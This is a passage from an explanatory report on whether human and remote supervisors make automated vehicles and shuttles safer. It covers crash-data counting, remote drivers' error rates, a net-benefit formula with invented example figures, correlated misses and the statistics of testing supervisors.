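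In the federal data, a supervisor's error can also be counted as the system's. Teoh and colleagues, like Chen and Shladover, count a crash as automated if the human took over just beforehand to avoid it. This stops companies from escaping blame by disengaging the system at the last moment, but it also makes a supervisor's bad swerve look like a software failure. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five of its remote-driving crashes, and in two of them it did not mark a remote operator in the field for one.

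Comparing "remote operator" crashes with "no operator" crashes in these data doesn't help either, because it would mostly measure the difference between Waymo and Cruise. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator for its own. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 involved Waymo cars.

### Remote drivers' errors

Direct evidence about remote staff's mistakes is rare. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainee remote drivers at Vay Technology, where Hans works. The trainees drove cars through Las Vegas over a data link, with a safety driver on board. They covered 14,292 km at an average of 21 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h).

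The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. Hans and Adamy left out interventions caused by technical faults or other road users' misbehaviour.

| What the remote driver did | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Began to leave the lane | 41 | 22% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19% |
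| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

About 61% of the errors involving other road users or obstacles happened below 6 mph (10 km/h), often at junctions. Below the same speed, remote drivers also made 44% of the lane errors, many of them during turns. Cars spend a lot of time at low speed at junctions and in turns, and the study doesn't give error rates per hour at each speed. Still, the results give operators little reason to assume that a remote driver will steer accurately just because the car is moving slowly.

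The trainees often noticed the problem but still responded badly. In 25 of the 27 late-braking cases among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, the driver had named the sign or signal aloud but braked too late or too little. Hans and Adamy suggest that the lack of physical driving sensations may be part of the reason. An operator that tests only whether remote staff notice hazards would miss this kind of error.

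Experience helped a great deal. For the three most common causes, drivers with less than 200 km of experience needed an intervention about every 38 km, and more experienced ones about every 290 km. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 km. But only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km. If the weaker ones left the programme early, their departure would account for part of the apparent learning.

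A safety driver judged the errors counted in these rates, and nobody knows how many would have caused a collision. The safety driver may also have missed some. The remote drivers had to announce each action beforehand, which made their mistakes easier to catch than those of a silent automated system.

If remote staff move a stranded car 100 metres at a time, an error every 78 km means one error in about 780 moves. The real error rate for stranded cars could be much higher, because they tend to be stuck in awkward places. Remote drivers who rarely drive would also take a long time to complete their first 400 km.

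### The net benefit per million kilometres

To decide whether a supervisor is worth having, we need to set the harm they avoid against the harm they cause over the same distance:

net benefit = F × B − I × H

F is the number of hazardous failures per million kilometres, meaning failures that would end in a collision if nobody acted. B is the average harm the supervisor avoids per hazardous failure, by preventing the collision or making it less severe, and a missed failure counts as zero. I is the number of potentially harmful interventions per million kilometres, and H is the average harm from each.

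The example uses a shuttle at 25 km/h and measures harm in serious injuries. In the earlier calculation with delays between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, each failure caused about 0.11 serious injuries if nobody intervened, and a supervisor reduced that by about 0.04. We assume supervisors achieve this reduction only if they are watching. We also assume 100 needless emergency stops per million kilometres, each with a one in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a passenger. The failure rates, attention levels and stopping figures are invented.

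| Stage of development | Hazardous failures | Supervisor watching | Injuries with no supervisor | Injuries avoided | Injuries caused | Injuries with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 90% of the time | 2.20 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Middle | 5 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Late | 1 | 30% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Here, as in Koopman's curve, attention declines as failures become rarer. The supervisor prevents substantial harm at first, almost none on balance in the middle stage, and causes more harm than they prevent at the end.

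Supervision breaks even when F × B equals I × H. With these numbers, that happens when the vehicle has 2.5 hazardous failures per million kilometres while the supervisor is watching. The less the supervisor watches, the more failures the vehicle must have before supervision prevents more harm than it causes.

| Supervisor watching | Break-even failures with 100 needless stops | Break-even failures with 20 needless stops |
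|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Cutting needless stops from 100 to 20 helps more than raising attention from 30% to 90%. Making each stop less dangerous has the same effect, so seat belts and a gentler stop command could keep a supervisor worthwhile for longer.

A supervisor who watches less may also make fewer needless stops. If needless stops fell in exact proportion to attention, the break-even point would stay at 2.5 failures, because the good and the harm the supervisor does would shrink by the same proportion. That assumption is probably too generous to inattentive supervisors, because someone who looks up suddenly may be more likely to stop the vehicle for no reason.

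Lower vehicle speed reduces B. At 10 km/h, a supervisor avoids perhaps 0.015 serious injuries per failure, so the break-even failure rate would more than double if needless stops stayed as harmful. Needless stops would probably be less harmful at that speed too, but nobody has measured by how much.

The example leaves out what the supervisor does after contact. Suppose that keeping the vehicle still avoids another 0.02 serious injuries per failure, and that even an inattentive supervisor can do this because the impact gets their attention. In the late stage, the benefit would rise from 0.012 to 0.032, which is less than the harm from 100 needless stops but more than the harm from 20. So an operator may still have a reason to keep supervisors even when it can no longer rely on them to prevent collisions.

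Even when the net benefit of supervision is near zero, the vehicle may not be ready to run alone. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.13 per million kilometres. In the middle stage, the shuttle would cause serious injuries at about four times that rate, with or without a supervisor. The operator should improve the vehicle or slow it down before debating who should supervise it.

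### When the person and the system fail together

Safety arguments sometimes multiply a system's error rate by its supervisor's to estimate how often both will miss a pedestrian. This works only if the supervisor is no more likely to miss a pedestrian whom the system has missed than any other pedestrian. In that case, if the system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the supervisor misses one in ten, both will miss one in 10,000. But darkness, glare, heavy rain and parked vans make people harder to see for both, so the true rate is probably higher.

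Consider a million encounters with pedestrians, 900,000 by day and 100,000 at night. These numbers are invented too.

| | By day | At night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System misses | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the supervisor also misses | 5% | 55% | |
| Both miss | 9 | 451 | 460 |

The supervisor misses 10% of the million encounters. Multiplying the supervisor's and system's average miss rates would predict 100 joint misses, but there are 460. The relevant figure is the supervisor's miss rate when the system has already failed, which is 46% here.

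Some evidence suggests that the same conditions trouble both human supervisors and automated vehicles. In *From Awareness to Intent*, drivers acted later in the dark and when the hazard was hidden at first. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, so this doesn't show that they perform worse then. But testing supervisors only in daylight would leave out the conditions in which many of these crashes happen.

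Remote supervisors share even more sources of error with the vehicle, because they usually see through its cameras. Mud on a lens can hide a pedestrian from both. An attendant looking through a window has an independent view, although a parked van can still block it. Vehicles also request help when a scene is hard to interpret, as with the school bus in Austin, so an agent's accuracy on ordinary pictures would poorly predict their accuracy on these scenes.

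Complacency also links the two. Even if road conditions never changed, a supervisor who has learned to trust the vehicle would be more likely to miss its failures.

Sometimes people and software have different weaknesses, so together they miss less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. A person may immediately recognise someone in a carnival costume whom the software can't classify. Operators can look for and use such differences, for instance by giving supervisors a separate camera or a different type of sensor. But they have to measure the supervisors' miss rate on the system's actual failures, since the average rate could be too high or too low.

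### Testing the arrangement

Staged failures can show how much harm supervisors prevent as well as how often they miss a failure. On a closed course, engineers can make the vehicle ignore a dummy pedestrian and give no warning. The supervisor shouldn't know whether or when this will happen on a given day. Most runs should contain no fault, so that supervisors don't learn to expect one and engineers can count needless stops. Some faults should occur late in a shift, at night and in rain, on the vehicle and controls that the supervisor will use in service.

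The vehicle should record when the hazard became visible, when the supervisor acted, when the brakes took effect and its speed at contact. Engineers then repeat the run without a supervisor to get the baseline impact speed. If the shuttle hits the dummy at 10 km/h instead of 25, the trial still counts as a failure under pass-or-fail scoring, although the chance of serious injury has dropped from about 11% to 3%. B in the net-benefit formula is the average reduction in risk over all trials, including those in which the supervisor did nothing.

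Real interventions provide a second source of evidence. Engineers can start from the recording just before the supervisor acted and simulate what the same version of the software would have done without the human. If the vehicle would have stopped by itself, the intervention was unnecessary. If it would have hit someone, the supervisor's contribution is the difference between the simulated and actual outcomes.

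Waymo has used a related method to test its software against human drivers. According to Chen and Shladover, the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. In the simulations, the software avoided the crash or made it less severe except when another vehicle struck the car it was driving from behind.

Replay becomes less reliable with every second simulated, because the recorded pedestrian might have reacted to the change in the vehicle's behavior. Engineers should therefore try a range of plausible pedestrian movements. They also need to feed the software the original sensor data, because a simulator that gives it everyone's exact position can't reproduce a failure to detect someone. An outside body should check at least a sample of the replays, since the developer has an interest in showing that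 its vehicle would have stopped.

The number of trials limits how low a miss rate a test can establish. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
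| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Testing ten supervisors 30 times each does not give 300 independent trials, because some people are consistently more alert than others and everyone learns from the first staged failure. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the 300 trials give only as much information as roughly 77 independent ones, and the upper limit is closer to 4% than 1%. It is better to test more supervisors a few times each and to analyse their first trials separately.

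The same rule applies to distance. Even if Tesla's 380,000 miles contained no injury crashes, the true rate could be as high as 7.9 per million miles, about twice Waymo's human benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers are in fatal crashes about 0.022 times per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without one to show a lower rate. That is more than 11,000 times the Las Vegas shuttle's estimated distance.

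Shuttle operators therefore can't wait for crash statistics to show whether their attendants help. They could run 300 staged failures in a few months, and repeat some of them whenever the software, the controls or the route changes. The 1% limit would apply only to the conditions they tested, so 300 daylight trials without a miss wouldn't show how often the same attendants would miss a pedestrian on a wet night.
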